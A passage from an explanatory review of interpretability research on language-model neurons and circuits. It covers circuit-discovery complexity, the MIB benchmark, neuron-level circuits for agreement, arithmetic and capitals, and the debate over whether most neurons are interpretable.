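The paper's experiments apply this test to linear probes. Probes on every layer of BERT told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random versions. As with SAEs, a probe on a random network can succeed by using information in the input words. In Pythia 160M, by contrast, the final layers represented the locations of places clearly better than layers with random weights.

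These results show why comparing a probe with random guessing is too easy a test, but they are not direct tests of circuits. Outperforming a random network is also too easy a test. In the example with neurons A and B, all three circuits describe something real, so comparing them with a random network would not distinguish between them.

The paper therefore also recommends that researchers state which behaviour and interventions an explanation covers, how large its errors are, and how much it changes with different data or random starting points. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them. Some of these checks take little compute even for large models, since they reuse recorded activations or randomize only one block. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

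### How hard is it to find the best circuit?

GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads can form about 2 × 10⁴³ different sets, too many to test them all. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines whether a cleverer search could avoid testing every set. It proves that, for MLPs, many versions of the problem, such as finding the smallest circuit that preserves a behaviour, are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Many versions remain hard even if an approximate answer is enough.

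Some less ambitious goals are tractable. An efficient algorithm can find a circuit that works and has at least one necessary part, although its other parts may be unnecessary. A computer can also easily find all the neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not to another, because it can check each neuron separately.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it does not show that finding circuits in real models is hopeless. Training neural networks is also hard in the worst case. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples, yet engineers routinely train far larger networks. But engineers can easily measure a trained network's performance, whereas a researcher who has found a small circuit cannot easily check whether a smaller one exists.

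Efficient searches can therefore fail without obvious signs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that a search that removes one part at a time can stop at the whole network even though a smaller valid circuit exists. This could happen if the unnecessary parts cancel each other out, so that removing any one of them would change the output but removing them all would not.

### Which problems do neuron descriptions share?

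Several of these problems also affect descriptions of single neurons. For example, the same neuron can be described as either AND or OR, depending on which activations count as "on". Description scores also depend on the choice of texts, and comparisons with random networks are useful here too. Self-repair matters if researchers test a description by ablating the neuron, but not if they only claim to describe what activates it.

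Other problems are specific to explanations that involve a group of units, such as circuits. The model's architecture determines what counts as a neuron, and a neuron's activation can be measured exactly. For a circuit, the researcher has to decide which units and connections to include, and what should replace the activations of everything else. The circuit's boundaries are therefore part of the hypothesis, and the explanation can be wrong about which parts belong together as well as about what they do.

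### A shared benchmark

When each study chooses its own prompts and ablations, it is hard to tell whether a new method is better or just had an easier test. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), holds these choices fixed. It uses four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, with one more trained to contain a known circuit.

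One part of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. Each method must produce circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If *f*(*k*) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share *k* of the connections, the main score is

distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*

A score of 0 is best, and random circuits scored about 0.7. Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall, scoring between 0.00 and 0.22 across the models and tasks.

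A method can score well on this measure without finding the right connections. Patching every connection individually gave an excellent distance of 0.02 on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, but on the model with a known circuit it ranked the correct connections worse than random scores did (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect). Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they ran this slow method on fewer examples, or because the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. The best method scored 0.81 on the known circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

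The other part of the benchmark tests whether a method can locate a variable, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. The researchers replace the supposed carry signal with the one from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the method has located the carry correctly, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. A method that uses the hypothesized algorithm to learn directions did best overall, but even in its best layer it predicted Llama's answers in only 65% of these carry tests.

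The benchmark can show which methods do better under a fixed set of interventions, and whether they beat random circuits. A different algorithm might pass the same tests, so passing them does not show that an explanation is the only one that works. The benchmark's fixed prompts also define the task by convention.

Mueller and colleagues also found that SAE features were no better than "neurons" for locating variables. They use "neurons" to mean the coordinates of any hidden vector, and in this part of the benchmark these came from the residual stream or the outputs of attention heads. The result is therefore evidence against using SAE features to locate variables, but the experiment did not include the neurons inside MLP layers.

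## Can circuits be built from neurons?

MIB was not the only benchmark to leave out the neurons inside MLP layers. When researchers compared SAE features with "neurons" as parts of a circuit, the "neurons" were usually entries of the MLP output, which there is little reason to expect to be individually meaningful. Arora and colleagues, from Transluce and Stanford, argued in a 2026 ICML paper that this choice had made neurons look worse than they are. They built circuits from MLP activations instead of MLP outputs and used a better method to estimate how much each neuron contributes.

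### From outputs to activations

The main test was the subject-verb agreement task that Marks and colleagues had used for SAE features. Llama 3.1 8B is given the start of a sentence and has to assign a higher probability to the verb that agrees with the subject than to the one that doesn't. The simplest of the four kinds of sentence begins with a phrase such as "The parents". The other three add a second noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to agree with "secretaries". For each kind, the researchers used 300 pairs of singular and plural examples to find a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it.

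To build a circuit of a given size, they estimated every unit's effect on the logit difference between the two verbs, kept the units with the largest effects, and set the rest to their average activations. They did this for MLP activations, MLP outputs, attention outputs, the residual stream, and the features of SAEs trained on the last three. Each SAE had eight times as many features as its input vector had entries, and a circuit could also include an SAE's error term. They could therefore compare every kind of unit at the same circuit size and on the same behaviour, which is fairer than comparing description scores.

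Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients to estimate the effects of MLP activations (neurons) and MLP outputs. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of outputs. They think this is because the activations have a privileged basis. The estimates fit this explanation, since a few neurons had very large effects, while the effects of output entries were spread more evenly. The top neurons were also distributed throughout the model, while the top output entries were nearly all in the last two layers.

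SAE features still needed somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. The second change closed this gap.

### How RelP estimates a neuron's effect

Attribution patching relies on the slope of the output at a unit's current activation, which can be misleading. RelP, short for relevance patching, uses the same formula but calculates the slope in a simplified copy of the model:

1. It treats attention patterns and the rescaling factors between layers as constants.
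2. It writes SiLU(*z*) as *z* × σ(*z*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and treats σ(*z*) as a constant.
3. It halves the slope wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, as a gated neuron does.

Suppose that a neuron's gate value is −3. SiLU(−3) is about −0.14, so raising the gate value to 0 raises the result by 0.14. But SiLU's slope at −3 is −0.088, and multiplying this by 3 gives an estimated change of −0.26, which has the wrong sign. RelP instead uses σ(−3), about 0.047, as the slope, which gives the correct change of 0.14.

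The third rule prevents double counting. With a gate value of 3 and an up value of 2, a neuron has an activation of about 5.7. Both values are proportional to the input, so multiplying the input by its slope gives 5.7 through the gate and another 5.7 through the up value. The total of 11.4 is twice the activation, so the rule halves it.

RelP needs only one backward pass, while integrated gradients took ten in this experiment. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared the method's estimates with the results of actual patching on 100 indirect object prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. Arora and colleagues had developed the same method independently, and they applied it to single neurons and the connections between them.

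RelP's advantage over ordinary attribution patching depends on the units. On MIB, where the units are whole attention heads and MLP layers, both methods had an average distance of 0.08 on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Agreement with about 200 neurons

With RelP, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement task. Neurons now did about as well as SAE features. Results were similar in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Neurons also did well when the search used only the original sentences, without a contrasting singular or plural version.

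This is strong evidence that circuits made of neurons don't have to be large, but more limited evidence that they help us understand the model. The task is a choice between two forms of a verb, and the experiment left the attention heads running, so the 200 neurons do not explain how information about the subject reaches the verb. The connections were also far less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the researchers needed roughly 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

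Many of the neurons do have a sensible role. In a circuit of 500 units for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", neurons in the middle layers represented whether the subject was plural, and those in the last layers represented the verb form. One neuron in layer 17 responded to plural nouns in several languages. But its automatic description mentioned "words indicating qualities or categories", and the researchers recognized its role only by reading the texts that activated it.

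### Dallas, Texas and Austin in neurons

Arora and colleagues then tried to reproduce the Dallas circuit that Anthropic had traced with learned features. They used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For each question, they kept every neuron responsible for at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. They also removed 12 neurons by hand because they were active on every task and seemed to carry no specific information.

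This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers read their automatic descriptions, picked out 23 that seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Examples of what they respond to or promote |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "capital" in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | "state" in several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
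| Texas | 2 | – |
| Say a capital | 4 | phrases that state what a capital is |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

The groups match those in Anthropic's circuit, but more loosely than the names suggest. Neither of the "Dallas" neurons is specifically about Dallas, and the researchers already knew which groups to look for when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons.

The better evidence comes from steering, in which the researchers multiplied the activations of a whole group of neurons by a number between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fit the groups' names. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer. The researchers chose the multiplier separately for each group, and a negative one switches a neuron to its other pole, which may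 have its own meaning. The results therefore show that the groups can control the answer in the expected way, but they show less about how much each group contributes in normal use.

A gentler test used only L23/N8079−, the neuron with the largest effect in the "say a capital" group. The researchers varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value. On most of the 50 questions, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The result is an exception to the pattern reported by Huang and colleagues, who had found no task on which patching a single neuron of GPT-2 XL changed the answer, although one neuron out of 257 is not a circuit.

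Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They wanted better descriptions and a principled way to group neurons, and their later system ADAG partly provides these. Their code was also slow because it ran many small calculations one after another. But neuron circuits need no second network and have no error nodes.

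### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Arithmetic is a good test of neuron circuits because researchers can list every possible input and check exactly when a neuron is active. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama 3 8B and three other models. They patched neurons individually and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the model's performance. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation.

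When the researchers plotted a neuron's activation for every pair of numbers, the pattern often matched a simple rule. One neuron in layer 24 was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the result had a particular remainder. Each rule that applies to "226 − 68" adds a little to the logit of 158, and no single rule gives the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this set of rules a "bag of heuristics".

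They defined several types of rule and assigned a neuron to a type if the prompts that activated it overlapped enough with those the rule covered. This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. They then ablated all the neurons of one type. On prompts that the rule covered, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, more than it fell on other prompts. One would expect a partial drop if several types of rule support each answer.

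The account also suggests why the model makes mistakes. Prompts it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than those it got right, but together these neurons gave the correct answer a smaller push. The difference in push was small, so it explains only part of the errors. Nikankin and colleagues note that people chose the types of rule, and that the models read a number such as 226 as one token. A model that reads one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently.

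### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a more organized mechanism in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The model answers questions like "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February in later layers. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could move six places round it.

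The researchers first trained a method to find a small set of directions in the residual stream that carried the answer after layer 18. They then looked for neurons in that layer whose output vectors pointed mostly along these directions. With a cutoff chosen by eye, they found 28 neurons for ordinary addition, or 0.2% of the layer. Nearly all the neurons they found for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28.

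| Task | Normal accuracy | The 28 set to zero | All others in layer 18 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |

The neurons fall into six groups, each with its own period: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A neuron with period 10 has similar activations when the sum is 4, 14 or 24. Within a group, each neuron adds its output vector in proportion to its activation, and together the vectors point to a position on a circle. For a sum *s* and a period *T*, the angle is

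θ = 360° × *s* / *T*

For 18 + 4 = 22, after subtracting full turns, the period-5 group points to 144°, the period-10 group to 72° and the period-20 group to 36°. The 144° angle also fits 17 and 27, the 72° angle fits 12 and 32, and the 36° angle fits 2 and 42. Groups with longer periods leave fewer possible answers.

The period-100 group alone could in principle identify any sum below 100, but neighbouring sums would be only 3.6° apart. The groups with shorter periods place them further apart. Two of the 28 neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones. When Feucht and colleagues set only those two to zero, the model gave more probability to neighbouring wrong answers.

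The gated design helps some of these neurons combine the two numbers. In the hours task, one period-5 neuron has a strong gate value when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and a strong up value when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. Because the neuron multiplies the two values, it responds most when both conditions hold, as they do for 15:00 plus six hours. By the researchers' measure, 17 of the 28 neurons split the two numbers between the gate and up values like this in the hours task.

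Feucht and colleagues also tested the claim that the model computes an ordinary sum. They patched activations from questions about months into addition prompts, using only the directions that carried the answers. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the predicted sum (such as 14 for "six months after August") or that sum plus 100. It never gave a month. Patching tests the intermediate step more directly than ablation does.

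The account has gaps. Keeping only the 28 neurons caused errors mainly when both numbers were large, so the cutoff probably missed some neurons with long periods. The 28 neurons were not sufficient on a reworded hours task about a flight, where accuracy was 39% normally, 20% with only those neurons in the layer and 23% without them. The model seemed to number weekdays strangely, with Monday as 5 in one experiment. The study also does not explain how later layers turn 14 into February.

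"Bag of heuristics" and "addition on several circles" to some extent describe similar neurons in different ways. A neuron that responds to sums with a certain remainder after division by five could fit either description. Feucht and colleagues also explain how such neurons combine, but only for one step in one layer. Nikankin and colleagues cover four operations and half of the model's layers.

Arora and colleagues traced circuits for 10,000 addition problems and found neurons that contributed almost only when the sum ended in a particular digit. Standard neuron descriptions would not have revealed most of this. The description of the best neuron for sums ending in 1 was about the word "and" before lists, and the description of a neuron for sums ending in 7 was about years such as 2017. Both descriptions came from ordinary text, where adding two numbers is rare.

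### Finding groups without choosing a task

In all these studies, researchers chose the task first. Shilov and colleagues, at Goodfire and Imperial College London, instead searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that work together on many different texts. They call such a group a neuron community. The search has four steps:

1. **Attribution.** For each of about ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia, mathematical texts and some smaller collections, estimate how much each neuron affects the model's top prediction. Keep the top five neurons in each layer.
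2. **Co-occurrence graph.** Connect two neurons if they appear together in these lists much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. **Clustering.** Use an algorithm to divide the graph into groups of closely connected neurons. Repeat this at six levels of detail and keep the groups with at most 128 neurons.
4. **Causal tests.** Test the groups on roughly nine million new prompts.

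For a neuron with activation *h*, the score in the first step is

|*h* × ∂ log *p* / ∂*h*|

where *p* is the probability of the model's top prediction. This needs only one backward pass per prompt. To check the score, the researchers looked at the top 40 neurons in layer 18 on arithmetic prompts. These included 17 of Feucht and colleagues' 28 addition neurons, and 14 of the 15 that matter for weekdays.

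The second step corrects for neurons that appear on many prompts' lists. Suppose that two neurons are each on the list for 1% of ten million prompts. By chance, they would appear together about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of about 30. If they appear together 1,300 times, which is more than nine standard deviations above chance, the method connects them. Two neurons that are each on the list for 10% of prompts would appear together about 100,000 times by chance, so appearing together 1,300 times would be no reason to connect them. The researchers also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the most important for more than 20% of prompts.

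The causal tests measure how far the model's predictions move, using KL divergence. They apply only to the last token position, and to some or all of the layers that contain the group:

- Necessity: set the group's neurons to zero. The divergence must be at least 0.7.
- Sufficiency: set all the other neurons in those layers to zero, except the "always on" ones. The divergence must be at most 0.2.
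- Layer necessity: set the group to zero as well, again keeping the "always on" neurons. The divergence must be at least 0.7.

The third test rules out trivial successes. If the model's output on a prompt hardly depends on the chosen layers, removing nearly all of their neurons doesn't hurt performance, so any group of neurons would seem sufficient.

### Six neurons for "an"

One of the groups contains the neurons, mentioned earlier, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". The model gives "essential" a probability of 75% after "Diagnostic services play an", but without the group its top prediction is "crucial". Shilov and colleagues tested six of the group's neurons, each in a different layer, on 8,000 prompts that ended in "an". They did not first check whether the group mattered for those prompts.

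| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median divergence |
|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 |
| All except the "always on" neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the six and the "always on" neurons | 0.053 |
| Six random neurons | Near zero |

The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, but on most of these prompts the model needed only ten, the six and four that are always on. The exceptions include common expressions such as "to give you an example", where the model predicted the next word even without the group.

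To see how the six neurons work together, the researchers left each possible combination of them active on 100 prompts and set the other neurons in the layers to zero, except those always on. The average divergence was 4.56 with none of the six and 0.06 with all of them. The strongest neuron, in layer 14, alone reduced it to 0.68, and adding one from layer 5 reduced it to 0.07. But removing the strongest neuron from the full group barely raised the divergence, because the others compensated. Removing it together with the layer-5 neuron raised the divergence to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20.

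Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting, in which the neurons have unequal votes and several combinations are enough to win. Other groups are less redundant. Removing a single neuron from a group that copies a name from earlier in the text raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A group's size therefore does not show how many of its neurons the model needs.

The search found thousands of groups. Some examples are:

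| Role | Neurons | Text | Top prediction | Without the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" | "are" | "is" |
| Detect a plural "s" | 9 | "Finally, some NGOs" | "are" | "leaders" |
| Copy a name from the text | 7 | A warning about a file named Delta.exe | "Delta" | "location" |
| Multiply | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | "47" | "43" |

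The researchers had a language model sort 5,281 groups by role. Common phrases, such as "each other", made up 42% of the groups. Grammar made up only 3% but accounted for 15% of the prompts that these groups helped explain, because the same few rules apply to so much text. Retrieval and computation accounted for about 3% of the prompts. Some labels may be wrong, but they suggest that most of the groups found so far handle local choices of wording.

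### What the coverage figure means

For 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. Stricter requirements gave lower figures:

| Requirement | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| At least one layer | 10.3% |
| At least one layer, with at most 16 neurons in the group | 6.7% |
| At least 4 layers | 8.7% |
| At least 12 layers | 3.3% |

There were thousands of groups and many sets of layers to try, so some groups would pass the tests by luck. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between the groups, keeping each neuron in its layer and each group at its original size. In a smaller version of the experiment, the shuffled groups covered about 3% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real groups. The real groups clearly did better than chance, but part of their coverage may come from neurons that are important by themselves and would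 pass the tests in almost any group.

A covered prompt is also far from fully explained. The tests replace only the neurons in the chosen layers at the last position, leaving intact the attention heads, the other MLP layers and everything the model computed at earlier positions. In the "an" example, the six neurons explain why the next word starts with a vowel, but the rest of the model determines why it is "essential" and not "important". A prompt counts towards the 10.3% even if a group explains the contribution of just one layer.

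Small groups of neurons could cover more than 10.3% of the prompts. The search can miss a group if its behaviour is rare in the data, if the attribution scores overlook some of its neurons, or if the neurons work at several token positions. The clustering also puts each neuron in only one group at each level of detail, although a neuron may belong to several. Adding more levels would not help much, since using 14 instead of six raised coverage only to 10.4%. Some of the remaining prompts may depend on computations that involve many neurons, but the experiment cannot distinguish these prompts from ones that depend on small groups the search missed.

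## Are most neurons in large language models understandable after all?

The circuits researchers have traced so far involve a small part of any model's neurons, so they don't show what the typical neuron is like. In October 2026, Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. This reversed Cammarata's earlier position. Cammarata had co-written *Zoom In*, which presented the best-known examples of neurons that each have several unrelated meanings, and later started the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL. By that project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

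Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and attributes most apparent polysemanticity to weak tools, old architectures and a tendency of neurons to expand to cover related concepts. If this is right, researchers can study neurons and their connections directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them.

### The cat, car and dog neurons again

*Zoom In* described a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car signal over several dog neurons. If this was superposition, later neurons had to recover the signal from that combination of dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination. This was the only circuit of its kind in *Zoom In*, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

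*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, says that under the new interpretation, the supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera. A car seen from the front therefore activates them, and their signal then passes to separate circuits for recognizing cars and dogs. Researchers had taken them for dog neurons partly because feature visualization kept producing dogs. The training images include far more dogs than cars, and once the image being adjusted starts to look like a dog, the procedure tends to keep it that way.

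Cammarata's team also re-examined the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. They kept the visualization closer to the activations that real images produce, and looked at what suppresses the neuron as well as what activates it. According to 高, the neuron detects V shapes and is suppressed by round ones. The V shapes include a fox's pointed face, a flame and the water jets of a fireboat.

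The foxes and flames are useful evidence because they show the neuron responding to things that are neither cats nor cars. But "V shape" is a loose description, and many images contain a V somewhere. A stricter test would measure how many V shapes fail to activate the neuron, and whether cat faces activate it more than other equally pointed objects do. The curve detectors in the same network went through this kind of test.

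Even if both new interpretations are correct, they explain only two examples in one image network. The neurons in Pythia that respond to "social security" and a huge variety of other phrases need a separate explanation.

### Retraining the image network

Stronger evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, a 2014 network, with newer architectural features that help deep layers learn. Cammarata and colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. In the retrained version, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret, although the network's size and training images had not changed. If the original neurons were hard to interpret because there were too few of them, the retrained network should have had the same problem.

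Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while the larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. Under superposition, we would instead expect a single neuron in a small network to respond to unrelated things.

高 describes a more extreme test in which Cammarata cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles.

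This is a weaker test of superposition than it seems. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, only rare features shared neurons, and curves are among the most common things in photographs, so the theory predicts little superposition in a layer that detects curves. Particular car models and dog breeds are much rarer, so the interpretable last layers of the small networks are better evidence. Still, a network that sorts photographs into categories has far fewer things to represent than a language model trained on a large part of the web.

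Some image networks have less clean neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, which is older than InceptionV1, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand. This fits Cammarata's claim that older architectures are messier, but it also means the result for the improved InceptionV1 may not hold for other networks.

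### Growing like a branch

Cammarata calls the process behind most of the remaining mixtures "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron comes to detect something related to what it already detects, then something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the neuron after training might conclude that it had two unrelated meanings.

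Recursive generalization would be another way for a neuron to become polysemantic without superposition, in addition to those that Chan lists. With superposition, meanings share a neuron because they don't interfere with each other, and many other groupings would have worked almost as well. Learning that a neuron responds to cats would then reveal little about its other meanings. With recursive generalization, each new meaning is linked to an earlier one, so a researcher who knows one meaning could use it to look for others.

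The problem is that a long enough chain can link almost anything, which makes such an explanation easy to invent afterwards. In an example from 高, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers could extend to other yellow things, round objects, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli.

Training history offers a test of this account. If it is right, "diy" should appear among a neuron's activations before "do it yourself", and new meanings should rarely appear without a link to an existing one. Cammarata has watched neurons grow during training and reports that the pattern has held everywhere so far, including in the least legible neurons of the original InceptionV1 architecture. A useful control would be to shuffle meanings between neurons and ask judges who don't know which sets are real to find a chain connecting each set. If they found equally good chains for the shuffled sets, the real chains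 would be weak evidence.

Superposition could also be absent from MLP neurons but present elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this in well-trained models that use close to their full capacity. The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 458,752 neurons write to a stream with only 4,096 entries. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more capacity than superposition saved.

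Linsefors also points out that when Goodfire researchers decomposed a model's weights, they found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there were neurons. That model had only 67 million parameters, so the result may not hold for larger models. If Linsefors is right, neurons could be good units for studying MLPs, but researchers would still need learned directions to interpret the residual stream.

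### Ninety percent of poles

For language models, Cammarata gives a preliminary estimate based on audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Share of neuron poles | Result |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2% to 4% | Not yet understood |

Dense and mixture-of-experts models gave roughly similar results, and Cammarata reports the same for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

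The 90% figure is not directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023. The earlier figure came from a smaller, much older model and depended on how well GPT-4's descriptions predicted activations, while the new one comes from judging how many jobs a pole has. The new figure also counts poles rather than neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles would have one main job in 81% of neurons, which is still a large majority.

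Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher who previously worked at Apollo Research and FAR.AI, thought the essay made several valuable contributions but was not yet convinced by its big claims, and worried that people were vastly overestimating the state of the field. Heimersheim replied before Goodfire's technical paper appeared, and the paper could have changed this view in either direction.

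### Tests on a 35-billion-parameter model

That paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, came out in November 2026. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The model has many MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Another block, the shared expert, processes every token.

The researchers first tested how much weak activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on each forward pass. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later layers came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. By contrast, nearly 90% of a unit's effect in the image classifier ResNet-50 came from outside its top 2% of images. If the pattern holds for other language models, describing only a neuron's strong activations leaves out less of its effect than it seemed to.

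Whether 2.9% is small depends on the comparison. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of about 8% was equivalent to cutting training compute by 88%. On the same curve, a 2.9% rise would be like cutting it by roughly half. A much larger model will have a different curve, but the discarded activations may still contribute something important. Tigges and colleagues also discuss restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, where both the gate and the up value are negative. These are usually weak, like the activations that revealed the "again" neuron's role in OLMo.

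To find out how many jobs a neuron has, the researchers looked at its connections:

1. They traced which earlier neurons drove the neuron's activation in a given context, and which later neurons used its output. Together these form a subcircuit.
2. They repeated this in different contexts and grouped similar subcircuits into "modes".
3. They compared how much each mode mattered to the model.

Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron was mainly about Colorado but had a rare mode for tornadoes. The method groups texts that the network handles in a similar way, even if they don't look alike to a person. It needs a rule for how similar two subcircuits must be to be grouped, and a stricter rule would produce more modes.

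Research agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers gave to a language model acting as a judge. Three of the tests measured different things:

| Test of the description | Result | An error the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: predict whether the neuron is active in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text | The description is too broad |
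| Simulation: predict the activation on each token | Recovers 73% of the restorable damage | The description is wrong about weak activations |
| Writing: produce text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens | The description leaves out other meanings |

Detection has the easiest baseline. Random passages rarely have anything to do with Colorado, so even the description "places in the United States" would separate most passages about Colorado from random ones. Using passages about Utah instead would make the test much harder. Huang and colleagues had found a similar weakness in Bills and colleagues' scores.

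An accuracy of 95% can also be less useful than it sounds if a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active in 1 of every 1,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both active and inactive passages. In 100,000 passages, the judge correctly identifies 95 of the 100 active ones but wrongly flags 4,995 inactive ones, so only about 2% of the flagged passages activate the neuron. This would be a poor way to search a large collection, although far better than choosing passages at random.

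Simulation is more demanding, because it measures whether the predicted activations can replace the neuron's real ones. The researchers ablate the neuron, which makes the model's predictions worse, and then substitute the activations that the judge predicts from the description. The 73% is the share of the recoverable damage that this substitution repairs. For example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that can be recovered, a simulation that scores 73% recovers about 0.058, or 58% of the total increase. The result applies only to high activations.

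If text written from a description strongly activates the neuron, the description captures something the neuron responds to. Beating the strongest activation in 10 billion tokens is hard, though text written for this purpose can contain far more of a concept than ordinary writing does. The test is weak evidence that the description is complete, because a description that mentioned only Colorado could pass even if the neuron also responded to tornadoes.

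All of these results also depend on the texts used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, random gibberish, jailbreaks, and "glitch tokens", which cause strange behaviour. It argues that an explanation is most valuable when it predicts what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation, and suggests checking whether the explanation is more informative than reading the prompt. A neuron that is easy to describe on ordinary text could behave differently on such inputs.

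### Fewer in proportion, more in number

Tigges and colleagues' sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extends it to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense. The study fixes the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measures how many neurons each model has to keep on each token.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold between the smallest and largest versions, so the number needed per token still rose:

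| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

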